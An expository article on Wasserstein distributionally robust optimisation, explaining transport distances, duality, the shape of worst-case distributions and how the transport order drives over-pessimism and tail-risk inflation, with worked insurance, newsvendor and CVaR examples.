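# Over-pessimism and tail-driven worst cases in Wasserstein distributionally robust learning

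## Training against a worst-case distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training models, or making other decisions, when the probability distribution of future data isn't known exactly. The modeller chooses a set of candidate distributions and picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In the Wasserstein version, the set contains every distribution within a given transport distance of the observed data.

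Ordinary training has no such set. It takes N observed examples z₁, …, z_N (for a classifier, each z is an input x together with its label y) and looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. It amounts to treating the data as a distribution, the empirical distribution P_N, which puts probability 1/N on each example.

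The formula offers no protection when the data change because it contains the loss only at the N observed points. Suppose there are three examples on a line, one from class A at 0 and two from class B at 1 and 3. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 and one that switches at 0.99 both make no mistakes, so they tie if the loss counts mistakes. If future inputs drift down by 0.05, the example at 1 moves to 0.95, and the second classifier gets a third of the population wrong while the first still gets everything right.

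Besides drift, *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points to instability when the sample is small. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a bias that appears even if training and test data come from the same source. Minimising training loss favours models that happen to suit the sample. On average, the chosen model's training loss is therefore lower than the best possible model's loss on fresh data, which in turn is no higher than the chosen model's own loss on fresh data. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse.

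The robust problem puts a maximisation inside the minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{Q\,:\,W_p(Q,\,P_N)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \;\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

This problem can be read as a game in which the modeller chooses θ, and an adversary who knows θ then picks the distribution Q with the highest expected loss from the ambiguity set, the ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution. (Strictly, the inner maximum is a supremum, since in some problems the adversary can only approach the worst case.) At ε = 0 the adversary has no choice, and the problem reduces to empirical risk minimisation. If ε is large enough that the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss, but it is hard to determine how large ε must be.

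### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

W_p is the Wasserstein distance of order p. Its definition rests on couplings, or transport plans. Picture P and Q as two piles of sand of equal weight. A coupling π is an instruction for turning one pile into the other: π(z, z′) is the amount that starts at z and ends at z′. The amounts leaving each place must add up to what P has there, and the amounts arriving must add up to what Q has there. Moving one unit over distance d costs d^p, and the distance between the piles is the p-th root of the cheapest total:

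$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

The three examples are again at 0, 1 and 3, with probability 1/3 each. Let Q put probability 1/3 at 1 and 2/3 at 3. Many transport plans turn the original distribution into Q, and three of them are enough to show how the order matters.

| Plan (each move carries probability 1/3) | Total cost, p = 1 | Total cost, p = 2 | Longest move |
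|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 3, the rest stay | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 → 1 and 1 → 3, the rest stays | 1 | 5/3 | 2 |
| 0 → 3, 1 → 3 and 3 → 1 | 7/3 | 17/3 | 3 |

The last plan is suboptimal at every order. The other two tie at order 1, where one long move has the same transport cost as two shorter moves that add up to the same distance. At order 2, the long move has nearly twice the transport cost. The second plan is optimal at both orders, so W₁ = 1 and W₂ = √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. As p tends to infinity, only the longest move matters, and W_∞ = 2. Kuhn and colleagues prove in their 2024 survey that, in general, the distance never decreases as p increases. At a fixed radius, the order-1 ball therefore contains the order-2 ball, which contains the order-∞ ball. Two robustness results with the same ε but different orders involve adversaries of different strength.

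The d inside the formula is the ground distance, the distance between two single examples, and the modeller has to choose it. For images a common choice is the largest change to any one pixel. Labels need a decision too. Most work on classifiers uses

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \infty\cdot \mathbb{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

so that changing a label costs infinitely much and the adversary can only alter inputs. This is an assumption about the world: it says that the inputs may shift and that the labels are right. A finite label cost, which Kuhn and colleagues also allow in their 2019 tutorial, lets the adversary flip some labels at a fixed charge.

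### One budget for everybody, or a limit on each example

The order p also settles how the adversary may divide the effort among examples, and much of the argument about pessimism turns on this. If the adversary simply displaces example i by a distance t_i, the new distribution is sure to stay in the ball when

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N t_i^{\,p} \le \varepsilon^p$$

The radius ε is a single budget shared by the whole data set, and the adversary can divide it unevenly. With 10,000 images and p = 2, the adversary can leave 9,900 unchanged and move the other 100 by 10ε each, because the mean squared distance is then 1% of (10ε)², which is ε². In general, an adversary who concentrates on a fraction f of the examples can move each of them by ε·f^(−1/p). When f is 1%, this distance is 100ε for p = 1, 10ε for p = 2 and about 3.2ε for p = 4. Limits on the inputs, such as the range of pixel values,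 may prevent the adversary from moving examples this far.

At p = ∞ the factor is 1 whatever the fraction, and the shared budget turns into a separate cap: no example may move further than ε. That is the rule in most research on adversarial examples, inputs with a small alteration that makes a classifier err. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, write out the equivalence. With p = ∞ the robust problem becomes

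$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

which is the adversarial training objective that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018. They describe p as an index of flexibility across images, alongside a second index for flexibility across the pixels of one image. The same group's follow-up, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, calls p = ∞ the pointwise threat and p = 2 the distributional one. An attacker of the distributional kind can save budget on images that the network already misclassifies and spend it elsewhere. Under a pointwise cap there is nothing to save, since what one image leaves unused is of no use to another.

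### The price of transport

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks hopeless, because there are infinitely many and most are not even discrete. Duality replaces the search with a minimisation over one number. For a given model and any finite order p ≥ 1, dropping θ from the notation:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\, \sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda\, d(z_i,z')^p\big]\Big\}$$

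The right-hand side is never below the left. To see this, let Q be any distribution in the ball, with a transport plan whose average cost is at most ε^p, and let λ ≥ 0. The expected loss under Q equals the average of ℓ(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p over the plan, plus λ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λε^p. Equality is harder to prove, but Gao and Kleywegt (2016) do so in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* for any order p ≥ 1 and any starting distribution, under a mild continuity condition on the loss. Their proof constructs distributions whose expected loss approaches the right-hand side, so it also shows where the adversary moves each example.

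Suppose the adversary had no budget but incurred a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. Each example would then be a separate problem, in which the adversary moves z_i to the z′ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty, or leaves it in place if no move raises the loss by more than the penalty. Minimising over λ finds the penalty at which these moves use exactly the budget ε^p. If the adversary can reach the maximum loss without using the whole budget, the optimal λ is zero. The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises when the budget grows slightly, which economists call a shadow price.

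With the examples still at 0, 1 and 3, the loss ℓ(z) = z, and p = 2, moving an example up by t adds t to its loss and incurs a penalty of λt². The best move is therefore t = 1/(2λ), for a net gain of 1/(4λ). The formula becomes λε² + 4/3 + 1/(4λ), where 4/3 is the average loss on the data. Its minimum is at λ = 1/(2ε), which gives a worst-case loss of 4/3 + ε. At a radius of 0.1, λ is 5 and every example moves up by 0.1; at a radius of 0.5, λ is 1 and every example moves up by 0.5. The moves are equal only because the loss has the same slope everywhere. If the loss had a steep region, the adversary would use more of the allowed movement on the examples that can reach it.

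The formula is of limited help for neural networks because the supremum over z′ is hard to compute and the optimal λ changes whenever the network does. Fixing λ in advance makes training feasible, but Bai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a fixed λ may be optimal for some budget yet far from optimal for the intended one.

### Reweighting in place of moving

An older kind of ambiguity set uses an f-divergence, also written φ-divergence. If the data put probability q_j on outcome j and a rival distribution puts p_j there, the divergence is Σ q_j f(p_j/q_j), for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best-known case. In the form relevant here, an f-divergence ball lets the adversary change the probabilities of observed examples but not move them or add new ones. The formula compares probabilities outcome by outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes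 are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with a photograph that has lost some contrast. Measured from the histogram of its grey levels, the true image lies at Kullback–Leibler divergence 5.05 and an absurdly dark version at only 2.33, so any ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance places the true image closer, at 30.7, compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

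Reweighting is closely related to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at tail level β is the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes. If eight of ten examples have loss 0.1 and the other two have losses 2 and 4, the mean loss is 0.68, while CVaR at level 0.2 is 3. CVaR is also the largest expected loss an adversary can produce by reweighting the N examples, if no example can get a probability above 1/(βN). Here that limit is one half, and the adversary puts one half on each of the two examples with the highest losses.

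### Three complaints in one word

Concerns about pessimism have driven this field from the start. According to Kuhn and colleagues' 2024 survey, researchers turned to distributional robustness because classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome, could be too conservative. They then moved from sets defined by means and variances to balls around the data, because sets of the first kind always include implausible distributions. Gao and Kleywegt make a similar argument for transport over f-divergence with their example of the dark photograph. Critics now call Wasserstein balls pessimistic too, and the word covers three different complaints.

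One concern is that the worst-case loss may be far higher than any loss the model will meet in use. *From Data to Decisions* (2017), which studies a ball defined by relative entropy, treats this as a tradeoff for reliability. A larger ball makes the real loss less likely to exceed the predicted one, but it also makes the predictions "more conservative (pessimistically biased)". The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues counts the bias as a merit, since robust models "under-promise and over-deliver". That is fair if the alternative is an estimate that is too low, but less comforting to someone who must set aside capital against the estimate. Even a badly inflated estimate can leave the model unchanged. If the adversary adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate, as in the ℓ(z) = z calculation, the ranking of candidates doesn't change and robust training returns the ordinary model.

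Another complaint is that the worst-case distribution is unrealistic. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) calls for outcomes that are "adverse but plausible", and a transport budget alone does not guarantee plausibility. Yet training against an unrealistic distribution can produce an ordinary model. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, order 1, infinite label cost and no limits on the inputs, the adversary approaches the worst case by moving an ever smaller amount of probability ever further away, which no real population would do. But Kuhn and colleagues show that the robust problem is then identical to minimising the average loss plus ε times a norm of the classifier's weights. This is standard regularisation, which practitioners used long before anyone interpreted it as training against an adversary.

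The most serious complaint about robust training is that it yields a worse model. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) shows that this can happen by constructing a problem with corrupted data in which the excess risk of standard Wasserstein training, or how much worse its model performs than the best achievable one, grows without bound. The example does not show how common the harm is. A higher average loss on the original data does not prove the complaint, because empirical risk minimisation has the lowest such average by definition. The comparison that matters is between the robust model and the one from empirical risk minimisation, on the shifts that their users have reason to expect.

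## What the worst-case distribution looks like

Whether a worst case is realistic depends on which examples the adversary moves and how far, and both can be read off the dual formula. At the optimal penalty λ*, a move from z_i to z′ pays only if it has a surplus, meaning that the added loss exceeds the price of transport:

$$\ell(z')-\ell(z_i) \;>\; \lambda^*\, d(z_i,z')^p$$

When two places tie for the largest surplus (staying put has a surplus of zero), the adversary can use either one or split the example's probability between them.

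An insurer pays the part of any damage above a deductible of 1, so its loss on damage of size z is max(0, z − 1). Of ten policyholders, nine had no damage and one had damage of 1.5, so the average loss is 0.05. With p = 2 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary's budget is 0.1² = 0.01.

For the policyholder at 1.5, the best upward move is t = 1/(2λ), as it was for the loss ℓ(z) = z. A policyholder at 0 has to cross the deductible first, so moving up by t adds only t − 1 to the loss. The largest possible surplus is then 1/(4λ) − 1, which is positive only if λ is below 1/4. If the adversary uses the whole budget on the policyholder at 1.5, the damage there rises by about 0.32, because 0.32²/10 is about 0.01. That makes λ* about 1.6, far too high for anyone else to move. The entire budget therefore goes to one example in ten, and the worst-case loss is 0.082.

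λ* falls as the radius grows, reaching 1/4 at a radius of about 0.63. At that point, the adversary does equally well by leaving a policyholder at 0 or moving them to 2. At a radius of 0.7, the budget is 0.49, and raising the damage of 1.5 by 2 uses 0.4 of it. Moving a second policyholder from 0 to 2 would take another 0.4, but only 0.09 remains, so the adversary moves 22.5% of that policyholder's probability to 2 and leaves the rest at 0.

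### At most one example splits in two

Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that puts probability on at most N + 1 points. In this distribution, at least N − 1 of the N examples each have all their probability at a single point, which may be where they started, and at most one example is split between two points.

The proof shows that even when several destinations tie, the adversary never needs more than two for any one example, so it only has to choose what fraction of each example goes to which. Choosing these N fractions between 0 and 1 under a single budget constraint is a linear program, and such a program always has a solution in which at most one fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is like filling a knapsack with goods that can be cut, where only the last item to go in may need cutting.

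*On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2020) gives a shorter proof by counting constraints. The transport plan must satisfy N constraints that fix the probability leaving each example, plus one for the budget. A linear program with N + 1 constraints has a solution with at most N + 1 nonzero entries. Earlier papers had proved bounds of N + 3 and then N + 2. N + 1 is the lowest bound that holds for all problems, because a 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives an instance where N points are too few.

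The theorem reduces a search over all distributions to a search over N + 1 points and their probabilities. The reduction can be large. In *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (2022), the optimisation problem that characterises the worst case has exponentially many variables, but under a growth condition on the loss, some worst-case distribution has at most N + 1 support points.

This result limits the number of support points in one worst-case distribution, but other worst-case distributions may have more. All N examples may still move. The result justifies thinking of the adversary as moving whole examples, at least when N is large and the one split example carries little weight. Gao and Kleywegt make this precise by cutting each example into K equal copies and letting the adversary move only whole copies. As K grows, the largest loss the adversary can cause this way approaches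 the true worst-case loss, and if λ* is above a threshold set by the growth of the loss, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(NK).

For a concave loss, the adversary gains nothing by splitting an example's probability mass between two destinations. Moving all of it to their average uses no more of the transport budget and produces at least as much loss. When the loss is convex, as the insurer's payout is, splitting the mass produces at least as much loss as moving it all to the average.

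### When no worst case exists

The theorem begins with "whenever a worst-case distribution exists", and sometimes none does. What matters is how fast the loss grows, far from the data, compared with the transport cost d^p. Yue and colleagues give conditions that are easy to check. The worst-case loss is finite exactly when some constant c and reference point z₀ satisfy

$$\ell(z)\le c\,\big[1+d(z,z_0)^p\big]\quad\text{for all } z$$

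If the same inequality holds with a power smaller than p, some distribution in the ball reaches the worst-case loss. On a bounded domain, such a distribution exists whenever the worst-case loss is finite.

When the loss grows faster than d^p, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Suppose that the only observation lies at 0, the loss is z², the order is 1 and the radius is 0.1. Moving probability 0.001 to 100 uses the whole radius and adds 10 to the expected loss. Moving probability 0.0001 to 1,000 uses the same amount and adds 100. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that a sensible formulation needs an order high enough for the transport cost to grow at least as fast as the loss.

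The delicate case is a loss that grows at the same rate as the transport cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, construct an example with the insurer's loss, max(0, z − 1), and a single observation at 0. Keep the radius at 0.1. Under order 1, moving the whole observation by 0.1 achieves nothing, because it stays below the deductible. Moving probability m by 0.1/m also uses exactly the budget, and gives an expected loss of

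$$m\left(\frac{0.1}{m}-1\right)=0.1-m$$

So the adversary does better by moving less probability farther. Placing probability 0.01 at 10 gives an expected loss of 0.09, and placing probability 0.001 at 100 gives 0.099. The supremum is 0.1, but no distribution reaches it. The loss at every point other than 0 is less than that point's distance from 0, so any distribution that moves probability away from 0 has an expected loss below its transport cost, which is at most 0.1.

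In the dual, if λ is below 1, the loss minus the transport penalty grows without bound as probability moves further away, so λ* = 1. At λ = 1, staying at 0 is strictly the best choice, even though it produces no loss. Each unit of probability moved past the deductible produces a loss 1 smaller than its transport penalty, because the deductible is 1. The total shortfall is therefore m, which the adversary can make as small as desired by moving less probability further.

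Using order 2 stops the adversary from moving probability arbitrarily far. It can move probability m a distance of at most 0.1/√m, which gives an expected loss of 0.1√m − m. This is highest at m = 0.0025, where the adversary moves that probability to 2 and the expected loss is 0.0025. Limiting the domain also works. If damage cannot exceed 2, the order-1 adversary moves probability 0.05 to 2, for an expected loss of 0.05.

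| Order | Largest possible damage | Probability moved | Destination | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.099 |
| 1 | no limit | tends to 0 | tends to infinity | 0.1, never reached |
| 2 | 2 or more, or no limit | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| ∞ | any of these | all of it | at most 0.1 | 0 |

At order 1, raising the limit on the domain from 2 to infinity only doubles the worst-case loss, but the point to which mass is moved goes from 2 to infinity. The worst-case loss is thus much less sensitive to the domain than the worst-case distribution is.

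The fall from 0.1 to 0.0025 overstates the effect of the higher order, because at a radius of 0.1 the budget also falls, from 0.1 to 0.01. With a radius of 0.45, the order-2 adversary moves probability 0.05 to 2, as the order-1 adversary does when damage is capped at 2. Order 2 determines how far the probability moves, but most of it still stays at the observed point. All of it moves only when the radius is at least 2.

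Even when the loss grows at the same rate as the transport cost, the worst case may not send probability off to infinity. Gao and Kleywegt also consider the loss 1 + z − 1/(1 + z) for z ≥ 0. Its slope approaches 1 for large z, like that of the insurer's loss, but it is steepest at 0, where the slope is 2. With one observation at 0, order 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves the entire observation to 0.1, for an expected loss of about 0.19. Moving probability 0.01 to 10 would use the same transport budget but give an expected loss of only about 0.11.

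Whether a worst-case distribution exists also depends on the data. In the earlier example with ten policyholders, the order-1 worst case exists because one policyholder's damage is already above the deductible. The adversary can raise that damage from 1.5 to 2.5, which increases the average loss by 0.1, the most that any distribution in the ball can add. If all ten damages had been 0, the adversary could have come arbitrarily close to this increase but not reached it.

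Kuhn and colleagues consider it an advantage that a Wasserstein ball allows a little probability to move anywhere. Future events may include "black swans", disasters unlike anything in the sample, and a Kullback–Leibler ball around the data excludes them. This is a good argument for an insurer with a real exposure to enormous claims, but a weaker one when the disaster appears only because the model's domain is unbounded. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want worst-case distributions for stress tests, which check a decision against a concrete adverse scenario, and a sequence of ever rarer and larger claims doesn't provide one.

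### What the escape does to a decision

Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calls the order-1 behaviour pathological and works out its effect on a newsvendor. Suppose newspapers cost 4.5 each and sell for 5, unsold copies are worthless, and the only recorded demand is 10, from a single day. An unsold copy loses nine times as much as a missed sale, so the order quantity that maximises expected profit is the tenth percentile of demand.

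Byeon lets demand take any value, including negative ones, which means that customers bring in papers and the newsvendor has to buy them at 5. In the limit, the order-1 adversary puts a vanishing probability on extremely negative demand, which adds 5ε to the expected loss whatever the newsvendor ordered. The robust order is therefore 10 papers at every radius, the same as without robustness. This worst case is absurd, but the harm here is that the robust model adds no protection. With Wasserstein order 2, the robust order falls by about 1.58 papers per unit of radius.

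Ruling out negative demand removes the absurdity, but the order-1 Wasserstein solution then becomes all or nothing. For any order x below 10, the adversary moves probability ε/10 from a demand of 10 to a demand of 0, which adds 0.5εx to the expected loss. Without this shift, the newsvendor would make a profit of 0.5x. The best order is therefore 10 papers if the radius ε is below 1, and none if it is above 1.

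At a radius of 1, the order-1 worst case is a 10% chance that nobody buys a paper. At the same radius, the order-2 solution is to stock 8.4 papers, and its worst case is a 10% chance that demand is 6.8. Both worst cases move the same amount of probability, but a newsvendor could take the second seriously.

Byeon finds a similar contrast on three facility-location problems, in which a planner has only five samples of the uncertain quantities. As the radius grows, the order-1 solutions at first match the non-robust ones, then switch quickly to those of classical robust optimisation. The order-2 solutions change more smoothly. Over 20 runs per radius, their median true cost was never higher than that of the order-1 solutions at any radius tested, so a different radius would not have made order 1 the better choice. This evidence is thin, because it comes from three planning problems that involve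 no learning, and Byeon changed the ground distance along with the order.

### When the budget spreads out

Under order 1, very different distributions can all be worst cases, even for a linear loss. With the loss ℓ(z) = z, examples at 0, 1 and 3, and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move every example up by 0.1, move only the one at 3 up by 0.3, or move 1% of the probability up by 10. Each choice raises the expected loss by exactly 0.1, the maximum. If a solver returns the last one, the concentration reflects only how the solver chose among tied solutions. Under order 2, the worst case for this loss is unique and moves every example equally, as in the earlier calculation.

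Smooth losses fall between these extremes. For a small radius, the loss near example i is close to a straight line with slope g_i, the length of the gradient. Under order 2, moving by t gains about g_i t and costs λt², so the best distance is g_i/(2λ). Choosing λ to use up the budget gives

$$t_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

In the worst-case distribution, each sample moves a distance proportional to the gradient of the loss. Byeon proves a version of this for two-stage problems that holds at any radius, with the gradient taken at the sample's destination.

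Even when the adversary moves points in proportion to their errors, a few points can use most of the budget, because the budget needed to move a point grows with the square of the distance. For example, with squared-error loss and four prediction errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the adversary under order 2 increases every error by the same percentage, whatever the radius. The point with the largest error moves five times as far as each of the others but uses 25/28 of the budget, or 89%.

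For any order p above 1, the same calculation gives distances proportional to g_i^{1/(p−1)}. An example where the loss is twice as steep moves twice as far under order 2, four times as far under order 1.5, and about a thousand times as far under order 1.1. Under order 4 it moves only 1.26 times as far, and the difference disappears as p tends to infinity. Lowering the order toward 1 therefore concentrates nearly all the movement on the steepest examples, even when slopes differ only modestly.

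At order 1, the straight-line approximation can fail however small the radius ε is. The insurer's loss has slope 0 at the observation, so the approximation gives no increase in loss for a small shift. Under order 2 this is nearly right, because the worst-case loss is ε²/4, which is far smaller than ε when the radius is small. Under order 1 the worst-case loss is ε, as large as if the observation were on the steep part of the loss.

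*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) covers the whole range of Wasserstein orders for quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen fraction α of outcomes should fall below. A point's residual is its outcome minus the prediction. For α = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 times the residual for points above the line and 0.1 times the size of the residual for points below it, so an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size.

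Under order 1, they give a worst case that shifts all points on or above the line by the same distance, in the direction that raises the residual fastest, and leaves the others alone. If there are no such points, the adversary can only approach the worst case, as with the policyholders below the deductible. Under order ∞ every point moves by ε, and its residual decides the direction. For orders in between, and for the optimal robust line, the top 1 − α of residuals move up and the rest move down, with distances that depend on α. Putting α = 0.9 into their formulas gives these moves:

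| Order | Top tenth of residuals | Other nine tenths | Budget spent on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if a tenth of the points are on or above the line) | up 10ε | none | 100% |
| 2 | up 3ε | down 0.33ε | 90% |
| 4 | up 1.61ε | down 0.78ε | 68% |
| ∞ | up ε | down ε | no shared budget |

The slopes are 0.9 and 0.1, so by the slope rule the top tenth moves nine times as far as the rest under order 2. Under order 1, the regression has more than one worst case, as the linear loss does. Zhang and colleagues describe the order-1 adversary as concentrating on the worst tail events, but in their worst case a point just above the line moves as far as the most extreme one. With 1,000 points, shifting the 100 highest by 10ε each adds as much loss as shifting one of them by 1,000ε, which is the kind of worst case that Byeon constructs for two-stage problems.

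### Which combinations concentrate

At any finite order, the budget concentrates on some examples when moving them adds far more loss per unit of budget than moving others. This happens even under order 2 if the loss is flat near most of the data and steep elsewhere, like the insurer's loss. CVaR puts the same kind of kink into any loss at the edge of the tail, and the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. When the slopes are similar at all examples and stay similar nearby, any order above 1 spreads the movement almost evenly, while order 1 allows concentration but doesn't require it.

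Probability can escape to infinity only if the domain is unbounded and the loss grows at least as fast as the transport cost. For linear models, the hinge, logistic and absolute-error losses grow linearly in the inputs, so with labels held fixed they can cause escape only at order 1. Squared error has an infinite worst case at order 1 and a finite one from order 2 upwards. When the loss and the transport cost grow at the same rate, probability escapes if the loss is steeper far away than at any observed example, but it need not escape if some example already lies where the loss is steepest. A bounded domain prevents escape, but at order 1 the worst case for a convex loss can still place a small probability at the boundary, so the modeller's choice of input bounds determines how extreme the worst case is.

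## How a small shift inflates tail risk

CVaR at tail level β averages the worst fraction β of losses, so an adversary trying to raise it has no reason to move the other losses. Deo (2025) points out in *On Design of Representative Distributionally Robust Formulations for Evaluation of Tail Risk* that CVaR is preferred in the Basel III accords on bank capital to value-at-risk, the threshold that losses exceed with probability β.

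Let the centre of the ball be some nominal distribution P of losses, either the empirical distribution or a curve fitted to the data. As with any other fraction of the data, an adversary who spends the whole budget on the worst fraction β can move each loss there by ε/β^(1/p). CVaR rises by exactly that distance:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Q)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(P)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta^{1/p}}$$

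No other plan raises the CVaR more. For any distribution in the ball, the fraction β of the probability that has the highest losses after the move had an average loss of at most the nominal CVaR before it. Even if the whole budget goes to this fraction, the average p-th power of its displacement is at most ε^p/β. Its average displacement is therefore at most ε/β^(1/p), because an average never exceeds the p-th root of the average p-th power.

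Kuhn and colleagues prove the same formula by duality for a linear loss θᵀz, with the last term multiplied by a norm of θ. A portfolio manager who minimises worst-case CVaR therefore penalises large positions, and under order 1 the penalty is a thousand times stronger at β = 0.001 than at β = 1. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives a more general formula. If a risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles, with weights that never fall as losses grow, its worst case exceeds its nominal value by ε times a norm of the weights. The mean has weight 1 everywhere, so its worst case is only ε higher. CVaR has weight 1/β on the tail and zero elsewhere, and the norm of these weights is β^(−1/p).

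Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. They exceed 6.9 with probability 0.001, and the average loss beyond that threshold, which is the CVaR at level 0.001, is 7.9. With a radius of 0.1, the order-1 adversary can add 0.1/0.001 = 100 to this CVaR, raising it to 107.9. The order-2 adversary can add about 3.2, raising it to 11.1. At either order, the adversary can raise the mean only from 1 to 1.1, so a radius that seems small relative to most of the data can still greatly increase the tail average.

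For orders above 1, Deo proves that the shift gives the only worst-case distribution, provided the nominal distribution is continuous at the threshold. The shifted distribution has an odd gap, which in the order-2 example runs from 6.9 to 10.1, with the top thousandth of losses above it. Under order 1 the shift would leave a gap from 6.9 to 106.9, but the adversary can instead stretch the tail, so that losses above 6.9 exceed that threshold by 101 on average rather than by 1. Stretching has the same transport cost and produces the same CVaR, but leaves no gap. An auditor who rejected the shifted distribution as unrealistic would therefore still have to consider the stretched one.

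### The same addition for every tail

The added term depends on the radius, the order and β, but not on the nominal distribution. Light-tailed losses therefore have the largest relative inflation, because the adversary adds the same amount to a smaller number. The table applies the formula, with a radius of 0.1, to three distributions with mean 1. The power law has tail index γ = 3, so the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−3).

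| Losses | CVaR, β = 0.001 | Multiplied by (order 1) | Multiplied by (order 2) | CVaR, β = one in a million | Multiplied by (order 1) | Multiplied by (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.4 | 24 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 16,800 | 18 |
| Exponential | 7.9 | 14 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 6,750 | 7.7 |
| Power law, index 3 | 10 | 11 | 1.3 | 100 | 1,001 | 2 |

The worst cases differ more in plausibility under the nominal model than the ratios indicate. Under the power law, a loss above 110 has a probability of about one in 4.5 million, which is remote but conceivable. Under the exponential distribution, a loss above 107.9 has a probability of about 10^(−47).

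In the revised version of the paper, Deo proves theorems about this pattern as β tends to zero at a fixed radius. For power-law tails with index γ > p, the logarithm of the worst-case risk divided by the logarithm of the nominal risk tends to γ/p. With p = 1 and γ = 3, for example, the worst-case risk grows roughly like the cube of the nominal risk. For Weibull-type tails, a class of lighter tails that includes the exponential and the normal, the ratio of logarithms tends to infinity. These limits arise because the added term grows like β^(−1/p) in both cases, while nominal CVaR grows like β^(−1/γ) for power-law tails and only like a power of log(1/β) for Weibull-type tails.

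These limits don't depend on the radius. A smaller radius delays the inflation without changing its eventual rate, which may appear only at very small β. For the power law in the table, the ratio of logarithms under order 1 is 2.0 at β = 0.001 and 2.5 at β = 0.000001, still well short of the limit of 3. At β = 0.05, the exact formula is a better guide. With a radius of 0.1, it adds 2 under order 1 and 0.45 under order 2.

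Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study how this inflation affects decisions. They ask, for instance, how much an electricity distributor must raise capacity to halve the chance of a shortfall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If demand is exponentially distributed with mean 1, capacity must rise by about 10%, from 6.9 to 7.6. To achieve the same reliability against every distribution in an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the distributor needs a capacity of about 108 for the first target and 209 for the second. Deo and Murthy show for a broad class of such problems that Wasserstein balls, Kullback–Leibler balls and sets defined by moments lead to exponentially higher costs as the target tightens. Sets that fix the distribution of each uncertain quantity separately, and some f-divergence balls, raise costs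 by at most a constant or logarithmic factor.

### Reweighting is sometimes milder

An f-divergence adversary cannot add new outcomes, so the far tail matters only when the centre distribution has an unbounded tail.

Suppose f(x) grows like x^k for large x, with k > 1. Multiplying an event's probability s by b then adds about s·b^k to the divergence, so b can be at most of order s^(−1/k). With k = 2, which is the χ² divergence, the adversary can raise a probability of one in a million to about one in a thousand, up to a factor that depends on the radius. Worst-case CVaR at level β therefore behaves like nominal CVaR at level β^(k/(k−1)), or β² for χ².

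Deo's theorems agree with this rough calculation. They assume that f is smooth and convex, has a minimum of zero at 1, and grows like a power k > 1. For power-law tails with index γ > k/(k−1), the ratio of the logarithm of the worst-case CVaR to that of the nominal CVaR tends to k/(k−1), so under χ² the worst-case CVaR grows roughly like the square of the nominal one. For Weibull-type tails, the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the nominal one tends to a constant, which under χ² is 2 for exponential losses and √2 for normal ones. If a power-law tail has γ between 1 and k/(k−1), the ball contains distributions with infinite mean and the worst-case CVaR is infinite. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows more slowly than any power above 1, and under it the worst-case CVaR is infinite for every power law and for Weibull-type tails heavier than the exponential.

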